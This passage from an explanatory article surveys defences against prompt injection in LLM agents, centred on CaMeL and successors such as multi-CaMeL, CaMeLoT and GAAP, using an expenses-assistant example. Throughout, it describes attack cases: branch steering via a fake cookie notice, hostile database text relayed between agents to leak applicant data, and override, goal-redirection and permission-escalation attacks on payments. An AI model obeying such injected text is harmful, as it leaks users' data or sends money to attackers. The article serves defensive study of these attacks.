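A sentence in the claim can't add a step that emails out the staff list, because the planning model has already finished writing the plan. This property is called control-flow integrity. But data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. If the second line instead had the quarantined model check whether the claim mentions an approval, a false note would make the answer yes, and the interpreter would correctly follow the plan and make a payment.

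In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and they describe an attack called branch steering. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. Clicking it took the agent to an attacker's website without departing from the plan.

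Separation also doesn't protect the values that pass through a plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis, describes an agent that consults its user's private notes before replying to an outsider's email. A hostile email can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. With tags and a policy on who may read the notes, the interpreter blocks the reply.

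### Trials of CaMeL's successors

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't fully protect a group of agents. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked one agent for information about job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinator and the agent that supplied the information treated it as data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the agent sending the summary. That agent took the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the information to an outsider.

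The multi-CaMeL defense gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. The trial used 949 attack cases per model, on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
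| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The strongest models had little room to improve against these familiar attacks. The reason to use CaMeL with them is to protect against attacks outside the benchmark, because control-flow integrity doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording.

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the planned program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the planning model a description of the path, and the model tries again. This allows rules about the order of actions, such as requiring human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote to test rules of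 this kind, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

For the expenses assistant, such a rule could require an approval lookup on every path to a payment. Checking the plan against the rule would prove that the plan performs the lookup, but something would still have to check what the lookup returns.

### The £4,800 claim with a protected payment tool

The expenses assistant doesn't need all this machinery to survive the four attacks on the £4,800 claim. Its payment tool can accept only a claim number from the model. The payment system uses both of the earlier safeguards, taking the sender's identity from the login session and looking up the approval itself. It also reads the amount and the claimant from the claim record, and checks that the approval is for that amount and comes from a manager entitled to give it. For a user u and a claim c, it enforces this rule and logs any refusal:

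pay(u, c) only if may_request(u, c) and (amount(c) ≤ £500 or approved(c))

In the worst case, each attack deceives the model completely and the model calls the payment tool.

| Attack | What the model believes | Why the payment fails |
|---|---|---|
| System override | The £500 limit no longer applies | The limit is in the payment system's settings, which text in the context can't change |
| Goal redirection | Its task is to clear the backlog | The new task doesn't create an approval |
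| Context poisoning | The manager has approved the claim | The database has no matching entry |
| Permission escalation | The sender is the finance director | The session belongs to a junior employee, who can't approve the claim |

All four attacks fail because the same fact is missing from a record that the attacker can't edit, so the payment system doesn't have to detect the attacks or tell them apart.

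### A £480 claim with an altered payee

Suppose the payment tool also accepts a bank account number, so that the company can pay suppliers. An employee submits a genuine £480 invoice, unaware that an attacker has replaced the account number in the attachment. The employee is allowed to request the payment, and amounts below £500 don't need approval, so the payment complies with the rule even though the money goes to the attacker.

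The missing check concerns where the account number came from. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments that would catch the change:

always (send_money → neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted)

A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or from the quarantined model. The altered account number came from an attachment, so the interpreter would block the payment. It would accept a number from the company's register of approved suppliers.

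Applied literally, the rule would also block honest invoices, because the amount comes from the attachment too. The company would have to confirm the amount against another record, such as a purchase order. A new supplier is harder to handle, because the invoice may have the only account number available. Someone then has to verify that number through another channel, such as a call to a known phone number.

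A trial by Ji and colleagues shows the same difficulty. A homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL planned the right steps in the right order and then gave the attacker access. A policy against IDs from messages would have stopped this but would also have rejected the daughter's real ID.

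An employee could also get a false £4,800 claim past a check on single payments by dividing it into ten claims of £480, each below the limit. To catch this, the payment system would need a rule about the total paid to one person over a period.

### What a guarantee covers

Each guarantee from these systems covers a specific kind of event. Control-flow integrity covers the choice of tool calls, while a policy on tags can guarantee that certain data never reaches certain recipients, or that certain arguments never come from untrusted sources. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a policy stops injected text from changing an email's subject or body but doesn't protect the recipient's address, which the agent takes from an untrusted message.

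*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system whose guarantee covers only the disclosure of private data. GAAP tracks each item of private data, asks the user before sending it to a new recipient, and remembers the answer for later tasks. Its design assumes that an attacker may control the model, and it blocked every disclosure attack in the paper's tests. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions are correct, so it might not stop a payment to the wrong person if the payment disclosed nothing new.

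A guarantee about tool calls does not ensure that the assistant's answers are true. If a manager asks for a summary of a claim, hostile text can make the quarantined model write that the receipts match when they don't. The assistant makes no forbidden call, but the manager may approve the claim because of the summary. The guarantee also does not prevent harmful actions that the policy allows, such as the £480 payment.

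The software also has to implement its design correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it, and their own system inherits this flaw. Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that an attacker who sees the arguments of a refused call may learn about the private notes in them, but seeing only the tool's name reveals nothing.

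### Human approval as another check

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow a tool call, the harness can refer the decision to a person. Most of the 15 commercial and open-source systems covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request a decision on one command or tool call at a time, and a single call may not be enough for the person to recognize the danger.

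Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, then ask permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

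Eighty volunteers each approved or rejected 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts and a statement of their combined effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice data, approved 24.2%.

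The extra information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the version that stated it did 7.9 points better than the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Volunteers took a median of 33.2 seconds to decide with that version and 16.3 with the ordinary prompt. They also approved fewer harmless requests with it, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. Employees would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which could make them less alert.

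Frequent approval prompts also tire users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user had turned off prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A harness that learned from these approvals could therefore allow actions that nobody had properly considered.

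Human approval is most useful when it is limited to a few consequential decisions and the screen shows the relevant evidence. For the altered invoice, the screen should show that the account number came from an attachment and differs from the one in the supplier register. An employee who sees only a request to approve a £480 payment has no reason to refuse.

### The dispute over cost

Supporters of strict rules can point to routine work, where the correct steps are known in advance, and can argue that the loss in task success is shrinking. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success for those two by less than one further point.

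Critics reply that benchmarks favour fixed plans. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to change its plan. Progent, which restricts tools by policy, also did badly there, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that most of the failures they saw occurred because a tool result revealed the need for a step that the plan didn't contain.

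Other trials also found large losses in task performance. On the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5% compared with 17.5% without a defence, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The computer-use agents that Foerster and colleagues built retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for screens it couldn't see.

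Policies can block legitimate work even when the model's plan is right. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with no attacker present, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks, because their policies prohibited the plans. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily help with these, but it might fix another 22 tasks that failed under both systems because the model's plan was wrong.

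*INFUSE* (2026) reports the least favourable results. A CaMeL-style check barely changed attack success, and Progent reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. But the tests used simplified versions that only controlled shell commands. The CaMeL-style check didn't include CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model, so its result doesn't apply to the full CaMeL design.

GAAP lets the agent revise its plan after seeing results, and it lowered task success by at most 10%. It restricts where data goes but leaves the order of steps open, so its guarantee is narrower than that of a system that fixes the plan in advance.

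Relaxing the rules is riskiest on the same open-ended tasks where strict rules hurt performance most. On AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time, whatever the defence, when the user had specified the whole task, but up to 77.8% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open. Shopping tasks showed a similar gap, but everyday errands did not.

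An operator can apply stricter checks to some tools than to others. The expenses assistant can read claims, search policies and draft replies in any order, while the payment tool enforces a fixed rule. If that rule wrongly refuses a payment, an employee has to wait for a manager, but the company may not recover a payment that a looser rule wrongly allows.
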